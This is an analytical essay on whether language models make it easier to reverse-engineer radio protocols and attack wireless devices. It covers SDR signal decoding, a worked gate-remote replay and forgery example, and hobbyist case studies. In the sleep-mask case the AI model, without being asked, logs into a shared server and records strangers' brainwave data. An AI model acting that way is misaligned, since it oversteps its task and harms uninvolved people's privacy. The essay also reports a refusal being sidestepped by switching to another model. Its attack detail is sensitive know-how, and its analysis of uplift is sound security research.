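# Do language models make it easier to reverse-engineer radio protocols and attack wireless devices?

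## How radio protocols are reverse-engineered, and why AI might make it easier

Gate remotes, fitness trackers, smart lamps and drones exchange short radio messages under a protocol, a set of rules for how a message looks, what it means and when a device may send it. Some protocols are public standards, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), the short-range standard that most wearables and small gadgets use. Many others are private. Manufacturers often write their own to save licensing fees, as *Automatic Wireless Protocol Reverse Engineering* (Pohl and Noack, 2019) explains, and these protocols have sometimes let thieves steal cars or enter houses without leaving a trace. Outsiders reverse-engineer such a protocol by recording what the device transmits, and sometimes by taking the device apart, until they understand the rules well enough to read its messages or write new ones.

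Security researchers reverse-engineer radio protocols to audit products, hobbyists to control their lamps with their own software, military analysts to learn how a captured drone's control link works, and thieves to steal. The work has usually required someone who understands radio signals, electronics and firmware (the software built into a device or chip), and few people understand all three. General-purpose language models now answer questions about all of them. Whether that makes wireless devices easier to attack depends on what made the work hard.

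### From a burst of radio to a valid message

Reverse-engineering a radio protocol starts with finding the signal. A software-defined radio (SDR) sends raw signal samples to a computer, where software does the processing that once required dedicated circuits. Ossmann, in *Rapid Radio Reversing* (2016), compares it to a sound card because it records every transmission in the band it covers, just as a sound card records every audible sound. The analyst presses a button on the target device and watches a live plot for a burst of energy. Public equipment-approval records often give the frequency in advance. This step mostly requires a feel for antennas and gain (amplification). Too little gain leaves the signal buried in noise, and too much distorts it and produces false peaks at frequencies where nothing is transmitting.

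The recording consists of I/Q samples, which are pairs of numbers that give the signal's strength and phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle) at each instant. For a pair (I, Q), the strength is √(I² + Q²), and the phase is the angle of the point (I, Q) from the origin. The rate at which that angle changes gives the signal's frequency relative to the one the radio is tuned to. A million pairs a second are enough for software to redraw the wave.

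The analyst next identifies the modulation, the way a transmitter carries bits by changing a wave's strength, frequency or phase. Demodulation recovers the bits. For simple devices, Ossmann's method is to look at a spectrogram, a plot of frequency against time, and check whether the signal's strength or frequency changes. A train of pulses at one frequency, separated by silence, is on-off keying, which is very common in slow, cheap devices. A steady signal that switches between distinct frequencies is frequency-shift keying. Faster or more elaborate schemes blur in the spectrogram, so the analyst needs digital signal processing, the mathematics of filtering and measuring sampled waves. Ossmann warns that learning enough of it to handle arbitrary systems can take years.

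To turn the wave into bits, the analyst must know how long each symbol (the shortest unit in which the signal changes) lasts and keep a clock in step with the transmitter's. They must also know the encoding, since some devices use two or three symbols for each bit. Most messages start with a preamble, an alternating pattern that alerts the receiver, followed by a synchronisation word that marks where the data begins. Much of the frustration in radio work comes from this stage, because the analyst can't get reliable bits without the symbol clock.

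After recovering the bits, the analyst has to work out which ones name the device, which carry the command, and which form a checksum, a short value computed from the rest so that the receiver can detect errors. The designers may also have scrambled the data to avoid long runs of ones or zeros, or added redundant bits for repairing errors, and the analyst has to undo any such changes. This work is mostly not about radio, and Ossmann finds people as likely to use pen and paper for it as SDR software. It often takes much longer than capturing the signal, and knowing how engineers usually design messages helps a lot.

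*Reverse Engineering of Communications Networks* (Teimouri and Kakaei Motlagh, 2017) describes much the same order for networks in general: the physical signal first, then framing and error-correcting codes, then the network layers, then the content. A mistake in an early step tends to ruin all the later ones.

The analyst also has to work out the authentication, which is how the receiver decides that a message came from a legitimate sender. This takes some cryptography, and it often depends on a secret key that is stored in the device's memory and never transmitted. Extracting the key may require opening the case and connecting to the chip through a hardware interface, such as a debug port, that can be used to control or inspect it. That work takes skills in electronics and firmware analysis, which are separate from radio skills.

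Finally, the analyst sends their own message, with the right frequency, timing, encoding and checksum, and checks whether the device reacts. This takes equipment that can transmit, which the cheapest SDRs can't.

A replay attack skips most of the chain. The attacker records a valid transmission and sends it again. Ossmann notes that the attacker doesn't need to understand the modulation or the encoding to do this.

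### An invented remote control

Suppose a remote control for a garden gate sends a burst whenever someone presses a button. The SDR records one million samples a second, so each sample covers one microsecond. The burst is a series of pulses at constant frequency, which suggests on-off keying. The shortest pulse lasts 400 samples, or 400 microseconds, and every longer pulse or gap is a whole multiple of that, so the remote sends 1,000,000 ÷ 400 = 2,500 symbols a second. If each symbol carries one bit, with a pulse for 1 and silence for 0, a 24-bit message lasts 24 × 400 microseconds, or 9.6 milliseconds, not counting the preamble. The analyst has then reduced 9,600 I/Q samples to 24 bits.

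Small errors in measuring the symbol length matter because they accumulate. If an analyst measures the symbol as 410 samples and reads each bit at its estimated middle, the reading point drifts further with every bit, and from the twenty-first onwards it falls in the neighbouring bit. A wrong guess at the encoding does worse damage. Manchester encoding, a common scheme, uses a pair of opposite symbols for each bit, so the same 9.6 milliseconds would hold only 12 bits.

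An analyst can't interpret the 24 bits from a single press alone, so they press buttons and compare the resulting messages. The table splits the message into groups to make it easier to read, but the analyst starts with an undivided string and has to work out where each group begins and ends.

| Press | Bits 1–12 | Bits 13–16 | Bits 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote A, "open" | 1010 0011 1100 | 0001 | 0001 0110 |
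| Remote A, "open" again | 1010 0011 1100 | 0001 | 0001 0111 |
| Remote A, "close" | 1010 0011 1100 | 0010 | 0001 1000 |
| Remote B, "open" | 1101 1001 0010 | 0001 | 1001 0001 |

The two "open" presses differ only in the last group of bits, which can't be the command because the button was the same. The "close" press also changes bits 13 to 16, so those bits hold the command. Over the three presses, the last group goes from 22 to 23 to 24 in decimal, so it is a counter. Remote B sends the same command bits for "open", but its first twelve bits are different, so those bits identify the remote.

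With only the three presses of Remote A, the analyst would have made a small mistake. As the counter goes from 22 to 24, only its last four bits change, so the four before them look like part of a fixed field. The counter's top bit doesn't change until the count reaches 128, about a hundred presses later.

If the gate's maker had left out the counter, every "open" message from Remote A would be identical, and a thief who recorded one could replay it to open the gate at any time. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent this. Cauquil and Cayre's *We Have A Deal*, which breaks wireless attacks down into their elementary operations, notes that an attacker can capture and replay even an encrypted exchange.

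The receiver stores the last count it accepted and ignores any message whose count isn't higher. Once the gate has acted on a message with count 23, replaying a recording of that message won't open it. But a thief who has worked out the table can compose a new message with Remote A's identifier, the "open" command and a count of 25, and the gate will open.

Cryptography can prevent that attack. The remote and receiver share a secret key, and the remote adds a tag computed from the identifier, the command, the count and the key. The receiver computes the tag too and checks that the two match. It rejects an old recording because the count is stale, and a forgery because a thief can't compute a valid tag without the key. A 32-bit tag would lengthen the message to 56 bits, which would take 22.4 milliseconds to send, so a thief would need about three years to send every possible tag back to back.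 A recording can still work if the receiver never picked up the original message, because that message's count stays fresh until the receiver gets a message with a higher count from the real remote.

Electronic Cats' *Recover frame structure and addressing*, a guide to testing radio devices, applies the same comparison of button presses to real products. It warns mainly that identification is not authentication. Many simple receivers act on any message with a known identifier, so an analyst who has recovered the layout knows everything the receiver checks. The guide recommends at least a changing counter, and preferably a keyed tag over the whole message.

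### Understanding, impersonation and control

People use "hacked" to describe achievements that vary widely in difficulty. Understanding a protocol means being able to read its messages and say what each part does. A hobbyist who decodes the transmissions of a sleep mask or a lighting remote has done at least this much. An attacker who understands a protocol directly gains information, but only if the messages are unencrypted or the attacker knows the key.

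To impersonate a legitimate device, an attacker must send messages that the receiver accepts. Understanding the protocol doesn't guarantee this. The Wi-Fi standard is public, for example, but a stranger still can't join a protected network without the password. Understanding isn't always necessary either, because a replay attack resends a recorded message without needing to decode it. Encryption doesn't always prevent impersonation. *Automatic Security Testing of the Wireless IoT* (Pohl, 2020) demonstrated an attack that opened a wireless door lock in real time, even though the lock used AES, a standard and very strong cipher. The attacker can still only make a device do what it was built to do, but for a door lock that includes unlocking the door.

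An over-the-air exploit takes control of a device, or extracts its secrets, by sending it crafted radio messages. The most serious kind lets the attacker run their own code on the device. The attacker needs a flaw in the firmware, typically one that lets a malformed message corrupt the device's memory, and must know the firmware well enough to use that corruption to take control. Recordings of normal traffic reveal little about the firmware or its flaws. However, the attacker may not need a key if the flaw is in code that handles messages before the device authenticates the sender.

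Cauquil and Cayre's scheme shows that this last skill is separate from the others. It reduces the common wireless attacks to eleven operations, including capturing, injecting, spoofing, jamming, forging and replaying, all of which move, block, store or alter messages. These operations could deliver a message that corrupts memory, but none of them would find the flaw that makes such a message work.

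### Tools that lowered the barrier before language models

SDRs existed for years before hobbyists could afford them. The RTL-SDR brought the price down to about $20, and Nardi (2026), in *RF Remote Cloning Without The Benefit Of An SDR*, finds it hard to overstate how much that changed for amateurs. The device could only receive, and its price was low because, as List (2026) explains in *WiFi Router Does Software-Defined Radio*, it is a digital television receiver that enthusiasts repurposed as a source of raw I/Q data.

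Ossmann's 2016 method aimed to make reverse engineering easier to learn rather than less expensive. The analyst uses an SDR only to identify the signal's frequency, modulation, symbol rate and opening pattern, then programs those settings into an inexpensive radio chip like those in ordinary gadgets. The chip recovers the clock in hardware and outputs symbols directly, so the analyst can skip most of the signal processing. The method works for slow, simple systems but fails when the chip doesn't support the target's modulation.

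Software gradually automated more of the work. Pohl and Noack (2018), in *Universal Radio Hacker*, described a free program for people who want to focus on protocol logic rather than signal processing. A Hackaday reviewer had already tried it in *Universal Radio Hacker* (2017) and had several packets as binary within ten minutes of installing it, though working out their meaning still took thought. To help with that step, Pohl and Noack's 2019 paper presented a framework that infers fields automatically. It tolerates the bit errors common in radio reception, takes signal strength into account, and accepts hints such as known device addresses. Pohl's thesis combined this with automatic detection of the modulation settings. *RFQuack* (2021) describes a toolkit that could lock on to a transmission and estimate its frequency and bit rate in under 33 milliseconds.

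The hardware has also kept getting cheaper. In October 2026 hobbyists found that a family of very common Wi-Fi chips could output raw I/Q samples, and they soon made the chips transmit as well. Hackaday's *Discovering SDRs Everywhere* (2026) says the cost of entry has fallen steeply.

A useful measure of a language model's contribution is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. A model that reads the bits from an on-off-keyed remote only matches what free software could do years ago. It is more interesting to look for uplift where the older tools fall short: unfamiliar encodings, authentication and firmware.

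### The argument that more people can now attack

The worry about language models rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Scarce expertise is what limits the number of people who can attack wireless devices.
2. Language models have that expertise.
3. A novice can apply it with cheap equipment.

If all of them hold, more people can attack. Each could fail separately.

There is decent evidence that expertise is scarce and slow to acquire. Ossmann refers to years of learning. In *TLF*, Hernandez and Bratus (2026) call firmware reverse-engineering a slow, expert discipline and say that characterising one device's radio through its firmware takes days or weeks. Galtier, Auriol and colleagues add that missing specifications hold back even professional auditors. This doesn't prove that expertise is the main limit on attackers, because attackers, unlike auditors, can choose easy targets.

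Whether models have the expertise depends on the step and on how they are used. In *SEMPRE*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested dividing messages into fields, on ordinary network protocols and not on radio. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of real fields a tool finds with the share of its finds that are real, where 1 is perfect. When they simply prompted OpenAI's o3, an old model by then, it scored 0.69 on the simplest of four protocols and under 0.50 on the other three. They then built o3 into a system that also runs the program receiving the messages and tracks what it does with each byte. That system averaged 0.76 on a broader set of protocols, where six older tools stayed below 0.40. The gain was large, but it required an expert-built framework and a copy of the receiving program, which someone with only a radio doesn't have.

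In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) had two stronger models reconstruct message formats from an iPhone's software. Of 7,788 fields, Claude Opus 4.8 got 1,069 wrong and Codex GPT Sol 5.6 got 1,980 wrong. Most of these errors came from a handful of early mistakes, each of which cut off everything beneath it, and nearly all of them decoded without warning. Leith concludes that using models directly in this way is unfit for forensic work, but that a model can write reliable analysis tools if someone can check the tools' output against known answers.

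An attacker may care less about these errors than Leith does. An auditor has to get every field right, including rare ones, but someone who wants to open a gate needs only one message that works, and can test each attempt by seeing whether the gate opens. Leith's figures are consistent with this, since the two models were right 94.2% and 95.9% of the time on fields that appeared in captured traffic. Moderately unreliable help may be good enough when a device gives quick, visible feedback, but it is much less useful when the only feedback is a lack of response, as with a wrong cryptographic tag.

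The claim that AI helps novices has the least support, because most of the striking examples come from people who were already skilled. Hackaday's *The Hidden Microcontroller Inside A LoRa Chip* (2026) agrees with the engineer who reverse-engineered a radio chip's hidden processor that the work would have been nearly impossible without language models. According to a summary of his conference talk, Laurie (2026), in *AI go Beep Boop!*, described spending six weeks failing to glitch a chip (disturb its operation to get past its protections) before a conversation with ChatGPT helped him do it in seven minutes. He then built an attack platform on a $7 board. Laurie is a well-known hardware hacker who knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI Can Do More Than Build Web Apps*, a blog post by the software company Semgrep, makes a more modest claim that seems easier to believe,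 that AI reduces the upfront research that keeps capable engineers out of unfamiliar fields. That would help people with related skills well before it helped complete beginners.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from device to device without human help. Giving more people the ability to clone a gate remote does not help create one. A worm requires an exploit that runs code on the target without any action by its owner, and the infected device's radio must be able to pass the attack on. Enough vulnerable devices must also be within range of each other, a condition that percolation theory makes precise.

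*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) identifies the exploit as the main bottleneck for worms on ordinary computer networks. Its best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, probably the two most costly cyberattacks ever. The attackers evidently already had everything else they needed. A worm also doesn't require many new attackers, since one with the right exploit is enough.

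### The rival view: equipment, testing, access and motive

Many of the facts above also fit a different account, in which knowledge was never the main limit on attackers. An attacker has to own or borrow a device like the target, get a clean signal from it, experiment, and come within range of the victim. Ossmann remarks that tuning and setting gain are very hard to do blind, and a model that receives only a typed description is in roughly that position. Equipment is inexpensive, but Cauquil and Cayre complain that most attack tools depend on hardware specific to one protocol. Many links also hop rapidly between frequencies, so an eavesdropper must work out the hopping pattern before decoding anything.

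Hernandez and Bratus give what is probably the best example of physical access to a device replacing much of the expertise needed to reverse-engineer its radio protocol. They attached a logic analyser, which records digital signals on a wire, to the connection between a drone modem's processor and its radio chip, rather than analysing the modem's firmware or radio signal. The processor has to send the chip its frequency and modulation settings over that connection, where the analyser can read them. From a 110-second recording, their software recovered the radio configuration and all 55 hopping channels in under a minute. They used a laptop and an analyser costing less than $300, and no language model.

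This approach did not remove all the work. Somebody must still write a decoder for each family of radio chips, and the contents of the modem's messages stayed unreadable because any encryption took place in the firmware before the data reached the wire. A model might well help write the decoder, but it can't physically set up the drone for testing.

Motive is harder to assess. Halstead and Righetti estimate the expected damage from a class of attackers as capability × willingness × damage, where the first two are probabilities, so extra capability adds little if hardly anyone wants to attack. Their history of computer worms suggests that plenty of people did. Individual hackers released worms regularly between 1998 and 2005, and the releases mostly stopped as vendors improved filtering and patching, apparently more because hackers lost the ability than because they lost interest. But the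 makers of Conficker, which infected about 10 million machines from 2008, never used it for a major attack because they feared prosecution. Radio probably strengthens this deterrent, since an attacker who must stand near each victim reaches fewer of them and is more likely to be caught. A radio worm would remove the need to stand nearby, which is one reason to treat it separately from the cloned gate remote.

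The two accounts predict different results for an experiment in which people of similar skill get the same devices, equipment and time, but only some get a language model. If expertise is the limit, those with the model should finish far more often. If physical work is the limit, both groups should get stuck on the same problems, such as a noisy capture, a chip they can't reach or a key that never leaves the device.

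## Two household devices decoded with an AI model: a sleep mask and a lighting remote

In February 2026 an engineer named Aimilios Hatzistamou asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to work out the Bluetooth protocol of a sleep mask he had bought through Kickstarter and build him a control panel for it. The mask records brain activity, plays audio, vibrates, heats up and stimulates the muscles around the eyes with small electric currents. Its phone app was rough and the mask kept disconnecting. The model could install and run programs on his computer. *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker* (Hatzistamou, 2026) reports that the model did more or less all of the work in one session of about 30 minutes.

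Another hobbyist, who publishes code under the name alxgmpr, decoded a remote control from the lighting company Lutron with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run software. The work took three days, required a soldering iron and relied on findings that other people had made years before. It was harder than decoding the mask mostly because the mask's phone app contained a complete copy of its protocol's rules, while the model had to infer the remote's rules from radio signals.

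### A hundred guesses, then the app

The model first scanned for Bluetooth Low Energy devices and found 35. It identified the mask by its serial number, connected, and found two channels, one for sending commands and one for receiving data. It then sent about a hundred messages in common formats. The mask accepted all of them but didn't reply.

Guessing was unlikely to work, because even a four-byte message can take about 4.3 billion values. A hundred guesses can do little more than check whether the maker adopted a well-known format. Blind probing sometimes works. Hackaday's *Writing An ESP32 Bluetooth Printer Driver In Two Acts* (2026) describes how Bas BotBerg ignored the manufacturer's app and sent data to a portable thermal printer until its motor ran and fed the paper. But cheap thermal printers often have similar protocols, which improves the odds, whereas few people have published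 anything about sleep masks that read brain activity.

So the model turned to the phone app. The usual decompiler, which converts an Android app back into readable Java code, was little help because the developers had used Flutter, a Google framework that compiles the program into machine code. The model instead searched the 9-megabyte file for the readable text that programmers leave in error messages, web addresses and function names. Hatzistamou calls this search the most productive step of the session. It found the names of fifteen functions that compose commands, debugging text that showed how the messages were laid out, and a login for the company's server.

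The names didn't include the numbers that stand for each command. To get those, the model downloaded and built a second decompiler that specialises in Flutter apps. Dart, the language behind Flutter, can store small whole numbers at twice their value, so the fixed numbers that frame every message appeared in the decompiled code at twice the correct values. The model halved them. The command codes did not need correcting, and the model used them to compose its first valid request. The mask returned its serial number and a list of its sensors, and then reported that its battery was at 83%. Vibration, heating, muscle stimulation and music soon worked too.

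Hatzistamou also published *Session Transcript (Summarized)*, a condensed record of the session, under the username aimihat. It mostly supports his account, with small differences. For example, he writes that the model fully mapped fifteen commands, but the record lists codes for fourteen, one of which isn't among the fifteen he names. The condensing may explain this mismatch.

### The owner's six messages

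The record contains six messages from Hatzistamou, and none explains how to reverse-engineer anything. He described the mask and what he wanted, gave its name, serial number and firmware version, and mentioned that it also used Wi-Fi. He named the app, told the model that he trusted it, supplied the app's installation file, and near the end asked for one test.

The app's installation file was probably his most valuable contribution. His blog post says Claude fetched the app, but in aimihat's record the model concludes that it needs the file, and he then supplies one from his downloads folder. Most phone owners could find such a file with a little searching.

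The model supplied the rest of the expertise. Its first reply set out a plan that included decompiling the app, and it later chose the tools, installed them and interpreted their output. The tools already existed, though. A security researcher, Wangwarunyoo, wrote the Flutter decompiler and presented it in *B(l)utter* at a 2023 conference. Someone who already knew how to take apart Flutter apps could have followed the same route without a model, perhaps nearly as fast. Few people have that knowledge, and Hatzistamou apparently didn't need it.

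Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* describes him as an AI engineer, which presumably helped him see that the task was possible and give a model free access to his computer. But he doesn't appear to have used technical knowledge of the mask, Bluetooth or app analysis at any point in the session. A novice could have typed the same six messages, so the case is better evidence than most that a novice can apply a model's expertise. The mask was also an easy target, because it needed no secret key that the app lacked and showed at once whether a command had worked.

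### Other people's brainwaves

The login the model found in the app was the same in every copy. It was for a server running MQTT, a common messaging system in which devices publish readings and subscribe to commands. When the model logged in, it received live data from about 25 of other people's devices. These included masks, air-quality monitors and sensors that detect whether someone is in a room, though Tom's Hardware reported them as 25 masks. The model recorded about 48 seconds of brain activity from each of two strangers, and its analysis suggested that one was dreaming and the other was in deep sleep.

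None of Hatzistamou's six messages asked the model to try logging in. It did so while it was still trying to work out the Bluetooth messages, when looking at the server was a reasonable way to learn more about them. Someone with no interest in other people's data could therefore end up with that data by asking a model to fix an annoying app.

Hatzistamou concludes that anyone who can read a stranger's brainwaves this way can also send electric impulses to the stranger's mask. This is plausible because every device shared one login, but he didn't demonstrate it. The one test he requested was to turn off the heating on one of his own masks through the server. The mask's address was unknown, so the model tried several, and the server accepted every message. Acceptance only means that the server will pass a message on to any device subscribed to that address. The record doesn't show the mask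 responding.

None of this was a radio attack. A person had to be near the mask to control it over Bluetooth, but could read strangers' data over the internet using a password that the company had given to every customer.

A robot vacuum case from the same month followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Sammy Azdoufal, whom PC Gamer describes as a software engineer, wanted to drive his DJI vacuum with a PlayStation controller and had Claude Code analyse the app. Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) explains that DJI's server checked for a valid access token but not which vacuum the token belonged to. Azdoufal ended up with access to more than 7,000 robots in two dozen countries, including camera feeds and floor plans. DJI has since closed the main hole. The number of devices exposed in these two cases reflects how the companies built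 their servers and is almost no evidence of how well a model handles radio.

### The companion app as a way round the radio

A companion app composes every message its device accepts, so the app's code must contain the protocol's rules, and anyone can download the app. The phone's Bluetooth chip handles frequency, modulation and timing. An analyst who starts from the app can therefore skip the first half of the usual work, such as recovering the symbol clock, and go straight to working out what the messages mean.

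People used this shortcut well before language models could. *Reverse Engineering the Cat Printer Bluetooth Protocol* (2021) describes decompiling the app of a $20 cat-shaped printer, with surprisingly good results. Academic researchers also start with the app. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) describes decompiling the Android app for Tile's tracking tags, then using a modified phone to record its Bluetooth messages and decrypt its internet traffic. Hackaday describes the usual hobbyist method as recording the phone's Bluetooth messages while pressing buttons in the app. This is the same comparison of button presses as in the gate example, but with a phone log instead of an SDR.

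Since the route is old, a model mainly saves labour. Tom's Hardware's *Dev hacks Coway air purifier to cut it off from the cloud* gives one estimate of how much. Scott Goldman had an AI operate an Android phone, read its Bluetooth logs and reconstruct the messages that set up his air purifier. That took about 20 minutes, and he thought it would have taken hours or even days by hand. His estimate is rough because he didn't do the work by hand. Claude had earlier refused to help him intercept the purifier's internet traffic, but ChatGPT agreed, so the refusal probably didn't hinder him much.

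*Reverse Engineering a Bluetooth Low Energy Thermal Printer for Cloud-Connected Production IoT* (Hasib, July 2026) describes reaching a similar result by comparing captured messages with each other and with an earlier community write-up about a cat-themed printer. Its account of the decoding mentions no AI model. Hasib may still have consulted one, but the method he describes doesn't need it.

Hasib got stuck on the Bluetooth channel and the checksum. His first commands went to the wrong channel and drew no response, even though he believed their format was correct. The checksum was the most delicate part, because the printer silently discards any message whose checksum is wrong. The model's hundred guesses at the mask also got no response. A model that reads the app can copy the channel and the checksum calculation directly, which should save much of this trouble. However, Hasib doesn't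 say how long the decoding took, so we can't tell from his study how much time a model would have saved him.

The app route works best when the manufacturer has done little to protect the messages, which seems to be common. *What You Code Is What We Prove* (2025) used language models to translate Bluetooth apps into a form that software can check for security flaws, and found widespread weaknesses. Bluetooth's own encryption protects the link between two devices, but it doesn't confirm after pairing that the other device is the right one, so manufacturers have to add that check themselves.

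Suppose the mask's maker had given each device its own key, kept the keys out of the app, and released each key only to the device's registered owner. The decompiled app would still have shown Hatzistamou how to communicate with his own mask, but it wouldn't have let him communicate with anyone else's.

### A remote control with wires on its buttons

Many of Lutron's remotes and dimmers use a proprietary protocol at 433 MHz. It is unencrypted and one-way, so the remote transmits and the dimmer never confirms receipt. During pairing, the dimmer stores the remote's identifier, and it then responds to messages that carry it. *Reverse Engineering Lutron Clear Connect A (433 MHz)* gives a practical reason for decoding the protocol. Lutron's product lines use much the same radio, but their firmware prevents them from pairing with each other, so a surplus module that costs less than $100 can't communicate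 with a $360 hub.

The author, alxgmpr, identifies as a software person who is "not particularly good at RF" (radio-frequency work). At first, they picked up the transmissions with an inexpensive SDR but couldn't make sense of the signals in isolation. They also tried replaying signals with a Flipper Zero, a pocket gadget popular with hobbyists, but the lights didn't react. A replay works only if the recorder preserves the signal, and this signal was more complicated than on-off keying.

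The author finally succeeded by building a test bench. They soldered wires to the button contacts of a real remote and connected them to relays, which are electrically controlled switches, so that a small computer could press the buttons. They paired the remote with a real dimmer, placed an SDR nearby, and gave Claude Code control of the relays and the SDR. The model could press a button, record the transmission, form a hypothesis about part of the message, and press another button to test it.

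The loop speeds up the slow part of the gate example, where the counter's top bit stayed hidden for about a hundred presses. A relay pressing once a second would make that many presses in under two minutes, and every recording would be correctly labelled without anyone at the bench. The model could also choose its next press to distinguish between two explanations, for instance by holding a button to see which parts of the message changed.

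Hatzistamou's model also tested its guesses by sending them to the mask and waiting for a response, but the guesses were wrong, and a wrong guess revealed almost nothing. In the Lutron tests, every button press produced a valid message from a genuine remote, so every trial provided information. A security engineer quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* similarly thinks computer accessories suit AI agents because they provide "something to iterate against".

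Feedback from a device can also be misleading. Nardi describes how a hobbyist, Henrikbiscuit, cloned a ceiling light's remote using two ordinary radio chips and no SDR. The light responded to only about 30% of his commands, so he suspected that the remote used a changing security code. He analysed a few dozen messages and found no sign of one. Correcting a transmission setting helped only slightly. The real cause was a missing preamble, which an SDR would have shown easily. Nardi mentions no AI in this project, and a model given only the same messages might not have avoided the false lead. The Lutron bench included an SDR, so the model had access to the whole transmission.

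The model also had earlier work to build on. Andrew Dodd and Corry Lazarowitz had worked out the modulation, the checksum formula, and the general framing of the messages years before. These are some of the hardest things to get from a raw recording, particularly for someone without a radio background. The author says the model worked through the remaining unknowns much faster than they could have by hand. The project didn't test whether the model could have found the modulation and the checksum by itself.

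After about three days of continuous work, the author got a Lutron dimmer to pair with a fake remote by sending a made-up identifier from a hobbyist radio module. The necessary transmitting hardware costs about $10. This is impersonation, not an over-the-air exploit. The dimmer was in pairing mode, which the author could arrange because they owned it.

The author hasn't worked out how to pair a home-made device with Lutron's bridge, a hub that connects dimmers to a home network. Pairing with the bridge involves a more complicated exchange, and the author has partial recordings of it but hasn't replayed them successfully. Without it, a home-made device can't set an exact brightness, read a dimmer's current state or change its settings. The test bench may have helped less here. Relays can repeat a button press thousands of times, but a pairing exchange also depends on the bridge and the dimmer,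 so it is harder to repeat on demand.

### The same hobbyist against encryption

Neither the sleep mask nor the Lutron remote had strong cryptography at the point where it was broken. The same author's later projects show how reverse-engineering goes when a protocol has strong cryptography.

Lutron's newer system encrypts its traffic. *Reverse Engineering Lutron Clear Connect Type X (2.4 GHz)* found that the system is built on Thread, an open standard for home networks, so existing tools could handle most of the protocol. The researcher got past the encryption by requesting the network's credentials from their own Lutron controller over their home network, not by breaking the cipher. They lost a lot of time to a number stored in one byte order and used in another, but could decrypt everything after fixing that.

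*Decrypting Ubiquiti SuperLink* is more informative about the model. SuperLink connects door and motion sensors to a gateway made by the networking company Ubiquiti. The author gave Claude the gateway's firmware and a decompiler to see how far it could get before they bought any hardware. They estimated that about 85% of the protocol could be recovered this way, including the message format, radio channels and encryption algorithms. The rest required a real gateway and sensor, which the author used to check how the system combined its keys with each message and what the sensor's reports meant.

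The author writes that the model produced no flashes of insight about the design, but that it quickly got through decompiled code that would have taken them weeks. The same seems true of the Lutron remote and the sleep mask. In all three projects, the model's advantage was doing a lot of skilled but fairly routine work quickly.

The author did not break SuperLink's encryption. Each sensor and its gateway agree on a new key during pairing, so the key isn't in the publicly available firmware. The author read the keys by logging in to their own gateway as an administrator, and points out that anyone with that access already controls the system. An outsider recording the radio traffic could still tell which sensor was transmitting and when, but not whether the door was open. An impostor gateway would work only against a sensor still in its factory state.

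Reports that someone decoded a device with AI can mislead readers about the danger to other people. An owner can open the case, press the buttons, put the device into pairing mode and get the keys from the controller. A burglar who wants to know if a door is open can do none of this, and understanding the protocol with a model's help doesn't make up for the missing access if the cryptography is sound. But a stranger has almost the same access as the owner when every customer has the same password, as with the mask.

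### What the expertise consisted of

The two cases involved different kinds of expertise. Hatzistamou's model replaced a specialist in taking apart phone apps, but little radio expertise. The Lutron model helped analyze the radio signals, but a person decided to build the bench, soldered it, chose the receiver and found the earlier research. The author says they contributed what they could, the hardware and their knowledge of the system, and handed the repetitive signal analysis to the model.

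This division of labour fits the view that models first help people who already have related skills. Wiring relays to a remote isn't very difficult, and a model could explain how to do it. It is harder to realise that controlling the remote would make it possible to study a baffling signal through a series of small experiments, and the author had already failed with the obvious methods before trying this one. A model might well have suggested this approach if asked, but there is no published record of who thought of the bench.

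Unlike the mask case, the Lutron project allows a comparison of one person's attempts with and without a model. The author got nowhere the first time, without a model, and succeeded the second time, with one. But by the second attempt, the author had also built the bench and was working with more determination. The bench would have improved on the first attempt even without a model. A model used without the bench would have had only the same isolated recordings that the author had already failed to make progress with. Researchers need a control group to separate these effects.

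### The failures that nobody posts

Nobody knows how many people have asked a model to decode a gadget and given up. The number of published successes is roughly

published successes = attempts × success rate × share of successes that people write up.

The number of blog posts is probably growing both because models have become much better at decoding devices and because many more people are trying, but the posts don't show how much each contributes. Twenty successes could come from a thousand attempts with a 2% success rate or from forty attempts with a 50% success rate.

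Failed attempts do leave some traces, usually in less visible places. *AO Smith Bluetooth control?* is a forum question from the owner of a new water heater, who had captured its unencrypted messages and believed they had found the commands for mode and temperature. But the heater requires the connection steps to happen in a strict order and disconnects if anything is out of place, so the owner was asking for help. The post mentions no AI, so it isn't evidence against models, but it does show that someone can get far with a protocol and still be unable to control the device. A failure like this is unlikely to make the technology news.

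The people who publish successes also have unusual technical skill. Hatzistamou is an AI engineer, Azdoufal is a software engineer, and alxgmpr is comfortable with microcontrollers and decompilers. Complete beginners may never write a technical account of a success or know enough to explain a failure.

The published cases probably make models look more reliable than they are, because failures tend to go unreported. They probably also leave out much of the use that would matter most for security, since a thief who decodes a gate remote has good reason to keep quiet, unlike a hobbyist who learns to control a lamp without its app.

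## Firmware inside radio chips and network equipment

The hobbyist who studied Ubiquiti's SuperLink recovered most of its protocol from firmware before buying any hardware. This is possible because a device's firmware has to specify how to build messages, when to send them, and how to check the ones that arrive. The firmware also contains the flaws that over-the-air exploits rely on, and sometimes the secret key.

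Firmware also controls what a radio chip can send and receive. One example is the ESP32, a family of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips made by Espressif, which cost about €2 each (Devreker, 2024, *ESP32 Open MAC*). Almost all of Espressif's software for the ESP32 is open source, but the libraries that run the radio aren't. Programmers can use those libraries to join a network or send a packet, but they can't make the radio do anything Espressif didn't provide for. Hackaday (2024) notes that with more flexible firmware, the same chip could imitate Apple's AirDrop or run a home-made mesh network.

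A radio chip's hardware can use protocols that the chip doesn't officially support. In *ESPwn32*, Cayre, Cauquil and Francillon (2023) reverse-engineered the ESP32's Bluetooth components, then changed only software to make the chip inject messages into networks that use such protocols.

### Getting the firmware and reading it

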